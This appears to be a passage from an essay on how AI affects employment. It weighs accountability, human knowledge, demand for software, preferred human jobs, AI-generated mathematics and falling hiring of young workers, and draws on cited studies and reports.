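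However, one person can be accountable for a lot of work. Cate's team is accountable for 931 changes a month without reading the code, and the maker of the diabetic eye program IDx-DR is liable for its errors even though no doctor checks each result. Accountability keeps many people employed only where the rules require someone to examine each case, as American public insurance does for radiology. If AI becomes clearly more accurate than the people who check it, patients and taxpayers may start to question why they are paying for those checks.

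People also know things that AI does not, such as why a company gives one customer special terms. Bret Taylor's company Sierra builds AI agents for customer service. According to an essay published by O'Reilly that quotes him, Sierra assigns each client an engineering team to work out all the important policies its agent has to follow. It employs people for this because AI cannot yet do it alone. An agent that could read a company's records and interview its staff might learn most of what those engineers learn.

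Some of this knowledge would remain with people however good AI became. For example, only the client who asked for duplicates to be removed from a list can say which result they wanted. But if an agent can ask the client about this as well as a programmer can, the programmer has no part in the conversation.

The O'Reilly essay puts more weight on demand for software, which grew enough after each supposed end of programming to need more programmers. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive and there are 20 times as many opportunities for useful software, the world needs twice as many programmers. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on how much of each project still needs a person:

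| Human work left in each project | Programmers needed for 20 times as many projects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times as many as before |
| 5% | The same number |
| 1% | A fifth as many |

Growth in demand cannot save jobs if agents also do nearly all of the additional work, so this reason for expecting work to remain depends heavily on AI's limits. It fits the history of programming, and the number of radiologists has grown too, but in both fields machines left people with a large share of each job.

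Finally, people may prefer a person even when a machine does the work equally well. Korinek and Suh use the term *nostalgic jobs* for jobs that society may decide to keep for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising after full automation becomes possible. A government could get a similar result by slowing automation. In their simulation, slower automation reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost everything that full automation would have produced.

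Such preferences for human workers would persist even if AI overcame its limits, though perhaps not forever. Korinek and Suh point out that human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer. The preference also protects some professions more than others. A patient may want to hear a cancer diagnosis from a doctor, but few people who use a hiring website care who wrote its code.

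### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test because machines have taken over much of what looked like its highest-level work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

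Machines can take over proofs of this kind more completely than they can take over code. The theorem's statement specifies what must be proved, and a program such as Lean checks every step, so no mathematician has to. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this is far less work than reading a long proof.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a stand-in for the real goal, understanding.

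If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, they cannot hand the work over entirely to AI, however much it improves, just as nobody can hire someone else to learn French for them. But that goal may not support as many jobs. An engineer can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and may see no reason to pay someone who does. AI might also become a better teacher than mathematicians, who would then spend more time learning from explanations than writing them.

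The medallists' answer also moves the definition of the work. People admired mathematicians for solving hard problems as well as for understanding them, and for a long time nobody had to separate the two. Programmers went through something similar when "programming" stopped meaning the choice of machine instructions. But programmers' new work produced something that customers wanted to buy, whereas mathematicians may have to persuade universities and governments that human understanding is worth paying for in itself. For now, people and machines work together. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

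### Who gets to move up

Even if higher-level work remains, beginners may not reach it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. But among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment of those in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that in France, too, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Employers may be keeping experienced staff and recruiting fewer beginners, as would be expected if AI were doing the tasks that beginners used to start with.

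Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the Canadian decline. A weak economy usually hurts new entrants first, because employers find it easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. The American gap is harder to explain this way, since it is between young people in exposed jobs and their peers, but exposed industries may have had other troubles.

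The O'Reilly essay includes two views of what beginners can do. The programmer Steve Yegge expects junior developers who master AI to outperform senior ones who refuse to use it. Osmani observes that senior engineers get good results because they keep correcting the AI, while juniors accept its output more readily and produce what he calls "house of cards code". Both could be right, since a beginner with AI may do better than an expert who refuses to use it and still be worth less to an employer than an expert who does use it. An employer who can get enough work from the expert with AI may not hire the beginner.

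Korinek and Suh reach a harsher result when they assume that workers differ in the most complex task they can do. As machines improve, they overtake the least skilled workers first. If some people can always do tasks that machines cannot, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead. The workers with the most valuable skills also lose the most when machines overtake them.

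The speed of change makes retraining harder. The economic historian James Bessen, whom the O'Reilly essay discusses, studied the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the early nineteenth century. Mill workers took about as long to reach full pay as apprentices had in the old craft, so the new work also required skill. But wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years, partly because owners kept the gains and partly because people needed decades to learn to use the machines well. Lowell's workers could expect their skills to remain useful, but if METR's trend continued, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year training course.
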